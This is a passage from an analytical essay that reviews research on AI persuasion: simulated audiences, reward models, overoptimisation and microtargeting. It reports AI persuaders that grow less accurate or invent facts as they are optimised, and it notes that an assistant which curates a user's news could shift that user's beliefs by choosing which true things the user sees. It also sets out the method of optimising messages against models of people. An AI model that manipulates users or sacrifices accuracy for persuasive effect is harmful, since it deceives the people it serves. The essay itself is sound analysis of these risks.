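Sceptics can point out that campaigns and companies have paid for tests for decades and found hardly any messages with a huge effect, though they would have made heavy use of any they found. Vavreck, one of the researchers behind the 2016 experiments, said in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* that "there are no game-changers". According to the article, political scientists generally agree that the volume of ads matters more than their artistry.

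How much this rules out depends on the number of messages tested. If something fails to turn up in N independent tries, we can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 3/N of cases. If none of the 617 Swayable ads had a true effect of 10 points or more, which fits the estimated spreads, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 200 such ads is that strong. Like the piranha argument, this is strong evidence that very persuasive messages aren't common, but weak evidence against rare ones that could still be found.

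Campaigns tested few variants, and one reply to the sceptic is that they tested too few. Swayable's clients compared about four ads at a time, and *TEA-Time* (2026) reports that no Upworthy test had more than 24 packages. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), employees of an online retail platform had been writing a few dozen push messages a month. The reply works only if the effects of political messages have a heavy tail, like the one in Meta's emails. If they follow a bell curve, testing many more ads would still find only small effects. None of these archives has enough ads to show whether the tail is heavy.

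The data better support a second reply, that most of the tested messages were short and went in one direction. The text chats with AI moved opinions on policy by about 14 points, while even a perfect search through a million ads like those of 2018 would find one with an effect of only about 9 points. Switching from an ad to a conversation therefore seems to matter more than finding the best ad. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of conversation, because opinions about a little-known policy are easier to move than votes. Ads, too, had nearly three times as much effect in the 2018 races as in the 2020 presidential race. After five to ten months, only about 2 points of the chats' effect remained.

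The third reply is that hardly anyone has optimised whole conversations. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports an attempt to do this for online shops, hotels and other businesses. The sales agent, Javo, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training compared replies that came before a sale or other progress with replies that came before the customer left. Over five months, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or to no agent. Twenty of the sites also assigned some visitors to human sales staff. Among visitors who started a chat, Javo turned 21.6% more into customers or qualified leads than the GPT-5.2 agent did.

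But Javo did only about as well as human staff, at 11.26% against 11.20%. The staff were ordinary employees, not star salespeople, so the result is no sign of superpersuasion. Tannenbaum also runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody outside it has reviewed the statistics. On the other hand, Javo had learned only from old conversations and didn't keep improving during the trial, and its makers had blocked tricks such as falsely claiming that stock was running out.

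The study's costs show why earlier testers didn't experiment with conversations. A chat cost $3.40 with a human salesperson and 6 cents with Javo, so a million test conversations would cost $3.4 million with human staff and $60,000 with the AI. Searching through conversations on this scale has only recently become cheap, so earlier testers' failure to find a game-changer is weak evidence about what such a search would find.

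## Optimizing against a model of the audience

An AI salesperson can hold a test conversation for 6 cents, but the test also needs a customer. A busy website doesn't have to pay for them. Someone who wants an AI to practise changing political or personal beliefs usually has to pay people to listen, and at $20 an hour a ten-minute chat costs $3.33. It would be far cheaper to let the AI practise on a model that predicts how people react.

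### Practising without people

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that persuasion becomes "an optimisation problem" for anyone who can simulate a listener accurately, because they can try many arguments on the simulation and see which ones work. Another commenter replied that minds are messy and that persuasion involves much more than picking arguments, but admitted to having no case against simulating someone and doing more of whatever works.

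The model of the listener can be a reward model or a simulated audience. A reward model learns from records of real people's reactions and gives each message a score that predicts how well it will do. A simulated audience replies in words, so an AI can hold whole conversations with it.

Simulation would help most in conversations, because they branch. If an AI considers 12 possible replies at each of seven turns, there are 12⁷, or about 36 million, sequences of replies, without counting the different things a listener might say. No experiment on people could cover them. With a simulated listener, the AI can play the conversation through to the end 50 times for each of the 12 candidate replies and average the final opinions, which takes 600 simulated conversations. It then sends the reply with the best average and waits for the real listener's answer.

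The proposal responds to the serious objection that persuasion can't be checked quickly and automatically. AI has become very good at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check an answer within seconds, so a model can practise on millions of problems. A commenter under the LessWrong post *The Three AI Pills* argued that there is "no scalable way to measure" how persuasive a reply was, so developers can't improve the skill by repeated training, and that a post's reach on social media is no substitute. A related worry is that AI has learned about people mainly by reading, which may teach it to predict them but gives it hardly any practice at influencing them. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, added that the training signal must be "non-goodhartable", meaning that a model can't raise its score without becoming more persuasive.

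AI models continued to become more persuasive after late 2024, although the commenter under *The Three AI Pills* also thought that progress had stopped by then. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 19 models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. But progress has been uneven, and another comment in the thread cites results in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 were more persuasive than the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That unevenness would make sense if persuasiveness has so far been a side effect of training for other things.

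By contrast, *Risks from AI persuasion*, the 2021 essay that proposed the two tests of a persuasive AI described earlier, counts persuasion among the tasks best suited to machine learning because feedback comes quickly. A conversation is short, and people can report their opinions straight afterwards. The essay estimates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats. It concedes that people don't always believe what they say they believe, and that an opinion given right after a chat may not last or affect what they do. Follow-up surveys would help, but they are slower and more expensive.

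Feedback on persuasion is available but takes resources to collect. The case for a model of the audience depends on how much the model can learn from a limited number of real conversations.

### A reward model that chose the replies

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of their own persuasive conversations, less than a five-hundredth of the number that $100 million would buy. Given a conversation up to some point, this reward model predicted how far the listener's opinion would move. In later experiments, the persuading AI wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at every turn, and participants saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n selection repeated throughout a conversation, without simulating the later turns.

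The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this had no clear effect. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the listener was easy to persuade, in which case copying it teaches the model nothing useful.

The next table compares the different ways of making AI more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
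|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same estimated size | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in basic training | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

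The prompt produced the 27% gain mentioned earlier. Using the reward model to choose replies raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. None of the three personalization methods the researchers tried added more than a point.

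The reward model helped commercial models much less. The researchers suggest that these models write much the same reply every time, which leaves little to choose from. The best-of-n formula shows how little. The best of 12 candidates is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and conversations lasted about seven turns. If the gains at each turn simply add up, then

2.32 / (7 × 1.63) ≈ 0.2 points

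is the spread between replies multiplied by the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' true effects. For the commercial models in the last experiment, which gained 0.8 points by choosing among 20 replies, the same calculation gives 0.06.

With 1,000 candidates at each turn instead of 12, the open models would gain 7 × 3.24 × 0.2, or about 4.6 points, which is twice the benefit for more than 80 times as many replies. The researchers also limited the search by using the same prompt for all candidates, such as an instruction to tell a story or cite evidence. They expect choosing among replies from different prompts to work better.

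To estimate the combined effect of all these changes, the researchers trained another predictor on the experimental conditions. It forecast how persuasive each combination of model, prompt, training and personalization would be, and the researchers picked the 500 conversations with the highest forecasts. The winner's curse shouldn't inflate the estimated effect, because each forecast came from a predictor that had not been trained on that conversation's result. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.5 points.

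### More persuasive and less accurate

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The AI's claims were fairly accurate overall, with 81% rated more true than false. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations with the highest forecasts, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. In the open models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

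When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and became, if anything, slightly less persuasive, which suggests that lies don't persuade better than facts. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model that has to keep making new claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. The density of claims would then persuade people, and the errors would be a by-product.

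This matters for search because the reward model predicted only changes in opinion, not whether a reply was true. Choosing replies by those predictions made the replies less accurate, although no one had asked for that.

### How well simulated audiences match people

Training a reward model requires thousands of real conversations on similar subjects. An off-the-shelf language model that could simulate the audience well enough would be much more convenient, because it requires no such data.

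By the earlier formulas, the best single-round test on a million people gains 2.65 points when the messages' effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. A simulated audience can easily score a million messages. If its scores and the true effects both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, choosing the message with the highest score gains 4.86 × r points. The simulation therefore beats the test on a million people when r is above 2.65 / 4.86, or about 0.55.

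Language models seem to be good at predicting the results of survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 forecast 476 effects from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Its forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and at 0.90 for experiments whose results it couldn't have read beforehand. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) adds that the forecasts were in many cases more reliable than those of human experts.

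But a persuader has a harder task. The 476 effects came from experiments on very different subjects, and it's easier to tell that one experiment will have a bigger effect than another than to rank 50 versions of the same message. Suppose the forecasting errors have a standard deviation of b and the true effects one of S. The correlation is then

S / √(S² + b²),

so a correlation of 0.85 means that b is 0.62 × S. If the versions of one message vary only a fifth as much as the effects of different experiments do, and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.62²), or about 0.31. That is well below 0.55. The predictor in Meta's email test, whose first choice did so badly with real recipients, had this harder kind of task.

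The success of Jung and An's headline predictor suggests that training on the right data should raise the correlation. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies that were not in its training data, the best model's predicted answers were 26% closer to real people's than before the training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

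A model's mistakes do more harm to a search for persuasive messages when they follow a pattern than when they are random. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a forecasting system on 276 experiments in real-life settings and found it was right 78% of the time. It did much worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. People hold strong views on these subjects, and persuaders would most like help with them.

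More detail about each person doesn't necessarily make a model of the audience more accurate. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer surveys as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. But stable opinions are easier to copy than reactions to a new argument. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) compared people with models of them in 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a person's answers and the model's. Detailed personal data also did little to improve forecasts of the group's average answer, which is what someone writing one message for everyone needs to predict.

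### Listeners who believe whatever they hear

None of these tests involved an audience that had to change its mind step by step. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, in conversations that were mostly four turns long. About half of the participants moved only 4 points on average. The others moved 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. Sorting people by how they moved will always produce a high group and a low one, but the early jump and partial return are specific patterns for a simulated listener to reproduce.

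The researchers then built three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model told to play a person with a given opinion. The second got the same instructions plus a map of related beliefs. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, for example, the map could include the belief that short videos shorten attention spans. The third also used the map. It split each message into separate claims, worked out which beliefs each claim supported and how strongly, and raised or lowered the probabilities of those beliefs by fixed rules. A language model then put the result into words.

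To check whether these listeners were too easily persuaded, Moore and colleagues tested them with a persuader that only repeated one sentence, saying that the proposition was true or that it was false. The ordinary language model moved 7.6 points further for this persuader than for GPT-5, and the one with the map in its instructions moved 9.8 points further. Only the calculating listener moved less for repetition than for GPT-5, by 6.9 points. In one case, GPT-5 raised the ordinary model's support for a proposition about governments' right to censor the internet from 2.7% to 3.0%, while repetition raised it to 92%.

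The choice of listener also changed which persuader looked best. Of the six persuaders, the repeated sentence ranked second against one language model and first against the other, ahead of leading models from several companies, but it ranked last against the calculating listener.

Moore and colleagues didn't try the repeated sentence on people, but four repetitions are very unlikely to persuade people more than a real argument would. So the ordinary language models are clearly poor stand-ins for an audience. The evidence that the calculating listener is a good stand-in is weaker. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the other two simulations, but the judge was another language model. Its final beliefs were only slightly closer than the other simulations' to those of real people who had started from similar positions, with an average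 error of 14.3 points compared with 14.5.

### How search finds the predictor's mistakes

A persuader who only wants to compare two arguments can live with a listener that sometimes believes bare assertions, because neither argument is likely to be one. Searching through many more messages makes the flaw much more serious. The score of a message is

predicted effect = true effect + error,

and a search for the highest score favours a high true effect and a large positive error equally. As the search gets longer, the tail of each distribution matters more. Messages far above average in true effect are rare. If messages with a huge error are less rare, they eventually take all the top places.

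A small example shows how the gains can turn into losses. Suppose the average message moves people by 6 points, and the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. The predictor is perfect except on one message in a thousand, where some feature, such as endless repetition, makes it forecast 20 points when the real effect is zero.

| Candidates | Average forecast for the winner | Its average true effect | With a perfect predictor |
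|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 9.9 |

With 100 candidates, the search has only a 10% chance of finding a flawed message, and the result is still a little better than with 10. With 1,000, the chance is 63%. With 10,000, it is practically certain, so the persuader ends up with a useless message and a forecast of 20 points. Unlike the winner's curse in human tests, this problem doesn't shrink with more scoring.

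The flaw can develop during the search. If a model trains on the predictor's scores, it gradually writes more of whatever the predictor overrates, so a feature that first appeared in one of every thousand messages can end up in all of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and searched for answers that the smaller ones liked. For best-of-n selection, the true gain followed

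d × (α − β × d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far a search over n candidates can move from ordinary answers. α describes how useful the predictor is at first, and β how quickly its mistakes reduce that benefit as d grows. The gain rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. If the peak came at 100 candidates, a quarter of the peak gain would be lost by 10,000 and all of it by about five million. Larger predictors with more training data allowed a longer search before the gain fell. The answers in this experiment weren't attempts at persuasion, so the shape of the curve is more relevant than any particular number.

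### What happened when models trained on simulated customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models to sell products, win votes and get likes from simulated audiences. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, apparently including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The model being trained wrote two versions of each message, the characters voted, and the model learned to write more like the winning version. In one variant, it also learned to predict the characters' comments on both versions.

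In simulation, the trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions, depending on the task, the model and the method. They also became less honest in most cases, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article had said at least 78. The most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, refers to a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the share of one model's posts that contained a number not found in the article. The share fell for the other model.

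Nearly all of these results are about simulated audiences, but El and Zou also tested one sales model on people. Thirty-eight participants compared its descriptions with the untrained model's and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), compared with 55.9% in simulation. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, though each participant made about 24, so the evidence is less certain than it looks. Dishonesty can't explain much of the preference, since training raised the share of misleading pitches only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

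Simulated practice worked here, and the mathematics of search suggests why. Each round chose between just two messages, and the model went through its training data once. Such a limited search has few chances to find a simulated customer's weak spots. The improvement was also modest, and the result doesn't show that gains from a search a thousand times as long would carry over equally well.

What a model learns to say depends partly on the simulated audience used in training, and a second audience gave a hint that quirks of the simulation were already affecting the results. When El and Zou replaced the film characters with profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, training still increased populist language and misleading sales pitches. But invented numbers in election speeches no longer increased on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour on social media fell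 slightly. The researchers also note that a real audience can use outside knowledge to catch and punish a made-up fact.

### What a little human data can fix

A searcher can avoid the worst of these problems by stopping early, but that gives up most of the benefit of being able to score so many messages. Another option is to use several different predictors and keep only the messages that all of them rate highly. This works if the predictors make different mistakes. But both of the language-model listeners built by Moore and colleagues overrated bare repetition, so combining them would not have fixed the flaw.

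New data from people are a better remedy. In the example with 10,000 candidates, about ten messages have the flaw, and they fill the top ten places. The searcher can show each of these messages to 200 people and compare the results with a control group of 200. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each measured effect has a standard error of 25 × √(2/200), or 2.5 points, so a real effect of zero is easy to tell from a forecast of 20. The test takes 2,200 people and, at $3.33 each, costs about $7,300. The searcher then retrains the predictor on the results. If it learns what the ten failures had in common, the next search finds a message with a real effect of nearly 10 points.

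A real predictor has many flaws, and testing exposes only those that affect the messages it currently scores highest. Developers therefore have to work in rounds, searching for high-scoring messages, testing them on people and retraining the predictor before searching again. The number of rounds needed depends on how quickly the predictor generalises from its failures, and nobody has published such a cycle for persuasive conversations. Because only the top-scoring messages are tested, the number of people needed grows with the number of rounds rather than the number of messages searched.

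This answers much of the objection about easily obtained feedback, but not all of it. Human tests correct the predictor only for what they measure. If the tests measure opinions five minutes after the conversation, the cycle will get better at changing opinions for five minutes. Retraining on follow-up surveys a month later would fix that, but each round would then take at least a month. In the study of 19 models, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and it isn't known whether the replies that move people most at first are also the ones whose effects last.

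### Inputs that bypass judgement

The predictor's mistakes described so far hinder the persuader because people don't share them. The most extreme forecasts of superpersuasion assume that people have similar weak spots, and that a good enough model of a person would reveal them.

The comparison is again with image-recognition software. A typical program reads a small picture as about 150,000 numbers and adds up evidence for each possible label. Someone with access to its internal workings can calculate, for every number, whether a slight increase makes "cat" more or less likely. Suppose a change of one brightness step moves the cat score by 0.0001. Changing every number by two steps in the helpful direction adds

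150,000 × 2 × 0.0001 = 30

to the score. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only 0.08. The picture looks the same to a person, but the program now sees a cat.

People aren't completely immune to such changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants saw two altered versions of a picture and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither version contained a cat, and there was no time limit. Participants chose the version altered to look like a cat to a computer more often than chance (50%), even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. The effect was slight with changes that small, and it only appeared because participants had to choose one of the two.

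Researchers found much stronger effects when they used better models of human vision. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary image-recognition models with models trained to resist small changes meant to fool them, which make mistakes more like ours. Small image changes designed with the ordinary models hardly affected what people saw, but changes of the same size designed with the resistant models often made people see a different kind of object, including one the researchers had picked in advance. This is good evidence that how strongly an input affects people can depend on how good a model was used to find it, and that weak results with a poor model don't prove that people are robust.

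*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) applied the idea to decisions. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate people playing simple games, trained a second AI to steer the imitation, and then had that AI play against new people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two boxes, either of which might contain a reward. The AI decided when to place the rewards but had to give both boxes the same number overall. It still got people to choose its target box about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for players with no preference. It did this partly by placing the other box's rewards when it expected the player to choose the target box, so the player would not see them. In another game, people had to press a button for some symbols and not for others. By arranging the order of the symbols, the AI got them to make almost a quarter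 more mistakes.

The second AI had practised only on simulated people, but its skill transferred to real ones, which supports the basic proposal more directly than the image studies do. However, the simulation was trained on data from people playing the same games, which had only a few possible moves and gave an immediate result after each. No one has comparable data on people deciding whether to leave a church or trust an adviser. The box game also isn't persuasion in the sense used here, since the AI changed what players earned without telling them anything.

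A hidden shortcut is less likely to exist for changing a considered belief than for any of these tasks. People recognize a cat in a fraction of a second, without reasoning. A belief about a bridge or a religion is connected to many others, and a person can compare a new message with them, sleep on it and ask a friend. A text also gives the attacker less to work with. A 200-word message has 200 places to make a change, rather than 150,000, and the reader sees every changed word and will notice if the result makes no sense. Nobody can calculate which way to change each word, either, without access to the reader's brain.

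These differences make it less likely that a sentence could work like an altered picture, but they offer less protection in situations like the box game, where the AI never had to get past anyone's judgement. The AI controlled what the players saw, and they learned sensibly from it. An assistant that picks someone's news and summarises their messages every day has some of the same control. It could change a belief by choosing which true things its user finds out, and the user's careful thinking would then help to change that belief.

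## Messages fitted to a detailed model of one person

A campaign that shows everyone the same advertisement has to choose the one that works best on average. A persuader who knows which argument suits each listener can do better. In the earlier invented example of the preacher, the professor and the comedian, matching gained 15 points. The real gain depends on how much people differ in what persuades them and on how well a persuader can identify those differences.

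### Common and personal effects

The effect of message j on listener i has four parts:

average effect + aᵢ + cⱼ + pᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢ is how easily this listener is persuaded of anything, cⱼ is how much better this message is than others for everyone, and pᵢⱼ is how well this particular message suits this particular listener. Let σ be the standard deviation of the common part, c, and τ that of the personal part, p. If both follow bell curves, using the best of ten messages on everyone gains 1.54σ. Choosing the best of the ten for each listener, with perfect knowledge, gains

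1.54 × √(σ² + τ²).

With σ at 1 point and τ at 0.5, the fitted message has an effect of 1.72 points, compared with 1.54 for the broadcast message, a difference that hardly justifies the extra effort. With τ at 2, the fitted message has an effect of 3.44 points, and a broadcaster would have to search through about 2,000 messages to match it.

But no persuader has perfect knowledge. If r is the correlation between the personal effects a persuader predicts and the true effects, τ in the formula becomes r × τ. The table gives the gain in points from ten messages when σ is 1.

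| Accuracy of the predictions (r) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same message for everyone) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 3.44 |

Experiments on personalization measure only the product of r and τ. If personalized messages do no better than generic ones, people may respond much alike (a small τ), or the persuader may have known too little about them (a small r). Measuring τ directly is very hard because each person in an experiment reads only one message. The spread of people's answers doesn't help much, because personal effects barely change it. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points without any message, a τ of 2 points would raise it only to 25.1, assuming personal effects are unrelated to people's starting opinions.

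The listener's general openness to persuasion, aᵢ, doesn't affect which message is best, because it adds the same amount to the effect of every message, but it can help a campaign decide whom to contact. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of average effects can miss a campaign's effects on the groups it targets. But openness is hard to predict from a questionnaire. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a scale designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion was only weakly and inconsistently related to how much an AI persuaded people. Of its ten parts, only the one on enjoying effortful thinking remained statistically significant after a correction for testing all ten. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that part were persuaded 3.9 percentage points less often, while people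 with expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade than others.

### Choosing among finished ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested the most direct version of the idea (described in MIT News' *Study*). They first showed more than 23,000 people video ads for either an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They trained a machine-learning model on the results to identify which ads worked on which kinds of people. The researchers then showed over 5,000 new participants a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model picked for someone like them.

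Choosing ads by a single trait, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If the best ad moved opinions by 3 points, targeted ads would move them by about 5. Because the second group was new, the advantage can't be due to the winner's curse. But using up to four traits worked no better than using one. The benefit also varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment imitating a less common kind of campaign. Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is "clearly not mind control", though often a good idea.

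Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, assembled a message for each person from parts. A message could open with hope or alarm, promise energy security or jobs, and propose bans, taxes or subsidies in each of five areas, which allows thousands of combinations. Each participant in a representative sample of British adults chose between two messages four times. The researchers used these choices to train a model to predict what individuals would like, and to build one message from the most popular parts.

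The popular message worked better overall than the individual messages, raising support for net zero policies from 42% in the control group to 52%. The individual messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action. This is serious evidence for the sceptics, because the persuader could vary the policies on offer as well as the arguments, and people are known to disagree about climate policies. However, the model had little to learn from, since four choices are not much evidence about any one person and it had to predict the tastes of people in a separate sample.

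### Writing for a profile

A language model can write a new message for each person, so it doesn't need a stock of finished ads. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this on 8,587 Americans. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. For most participants, it received between one and nine of these facts, picked at random, and instructions to use them without mentioning them. Some participants got a generic message, and others got one written for somebody with different traits.

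| Message | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Written for nobody in particular | 6.20 |
| Written for the reader's true traits | 4.83 |
| Written for false traits | 3.12 |

The generic message did best, but its lead over the correctly targeted message could be due to chance. The reported P-value implies that targeting did anywhere from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better than the generic message. Targeting based on nine facts about a person worked no better than targeting based on one.

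A skilled persuader could ignore information that doesn't help, so knowing more about a listener should never make the persuader's best message worse. If the generic message really was better, GPT-4 used the information badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest it may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce each group to a stereotype. They also consider the simpler possibility that the best arguments are the same for almost everybody, and cite earlier studies in which political messages shifted different groups' views by similar amounts.

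The messages for false traits provide a rough way to separate the effect of personal fit from that of strong general arguments. Correctly targeted messages did 1.7 points better than falsely targeted ones, which suggests that personal fit helps. Generic messages did 3.1 points better than falsely targeted ones, perhaps because GPT-4 was free to use its strongest general arguments. If a persuader could combine both advantages and they simply added up, its message would move readers by 7.9 points. Both differences may overstate these effects, because a badly fitting message could put people off, and the 1.7-point difference could also be due to chance. Still, a larger effect from general arguments than from personal fit is consistent with Stafford's view in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that ads differ from one another far more than personalized ads differ from the rest.

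Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 a fuller profile of each person, covering age, race, religion, income, occupation, city, party and initial opinion. They ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on how schools handle politics with 1,819. They compared a generic message, a customized one and two kinds of six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 also had the profile. Most of these moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither customization nor conversation clearly helped. The weakest was the conversation in which GPT-4 added no arguments of its own and only asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves.

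These experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, which is enough to count against a persuader with perfect knowledge and a τ of 2, since it would beat the best common message by 1.9 points. At a τ of 0.5, the advantage would be only 0.18 points, and an experiment would need about 300,000 people per group to detect it if individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points.

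Customization also changed the presentation of the messages more than their arguments. When Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument of every message, the arguments for a given side were largely the same whether or not GPT-4 had information about the reader. This may be because the same arguments are best for everyone, or because GPT-4 couldn't produce better ones for a particular reader.

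### A debate won by personal information, and a correction

For over a year, the best-known evidence for personalized AI persuasion was *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Nine hundred people each debated either another participant or GPT-4 by text for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent had six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

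When GPT-4 had information about the person it was debating, the odds of that person agreeing more with its side afterwards were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people, with an interval from 26% to 161%. The odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 when it lacked the information and 16% lower with human opponents who had it, but either of these two differences could be due to chance.

Only the informed AI clearly beat the humans, but showing that the personal information made the difference requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other. The article originally reported a P-value of 0.04 for this comparison, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error, which raised the P-value to 0.07. The estimated advantage of 49% has an interval from −3% to +128%.

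The correction changed the headline more than the evidence. A 49% advantage in odds means the informed version would do better in about 60% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. That would be a useful gain, but 150 debates per version are too few to tell whether it is real. It is less surprising that the humans didn't benefit, since they had a few minutes to write each argument and no practice at using six facts about a stranger to improve it.

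### Why personality studies look more favourable

Other researchers match messages to personality and usually report success. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for people with different traits. When an iPhone ad was written for extraverts, participants said they would pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation they were more extraverted. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) found small but consistent benefits in four studies of political ads. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports the advantage in three more studies, even when a popup warned people about the targeting.

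Part of the disagreement comes from researchers' choice of comparison. Matz and colleagues compared people whom an ad suited with people whom it suited less. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, well-fitting messages did 1.7 points better than badly fitting ones but 1.4 points worse than the generic message. A campaign deciding whether to pay for personal data needs the comparison with a good generic message.

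The studies also measure different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an ad. They calculated that matching would "persuade" 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, but "persuade" here means only that those people would rate the ad above the middle of a five-point scale. A viewer can rate an ad highly because it seems meant for people like her and still vote as before. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion adapted to people's physiological signals, cites charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

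Matz and colleagues ran field experiments on Facebook in 2017 that measured actual purchases. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the experiments involved over 3.5 million people, and that ads matched to predicted extraversion or openness changed what people bought. Purchases are better evidence than ratings, but choosing a face cream or a game isn't much like changing one's mind about immigration. Shoppers have few facts to weigh, and a matching tone may be enough to persuade them.

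More recent tests with real stakes have had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalized donation appeals raised more than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person consistently did worst. Sorace and colleagues similarly found that messages people were expected to dislike reduced support by more than well-chosen ones increased it.

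This imbalance matters when the persuader's model of the listener is mediocre. Suppose a well-fitted message gains 1 point over the generic message and a badly fitted one loses 2. Personalization then beats the generic message on average only if the persuader gets the fit right more than two thirds of the time. A cautious persuader would send the generic message to anyone it didn't understand well.

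### What a richer profile could add

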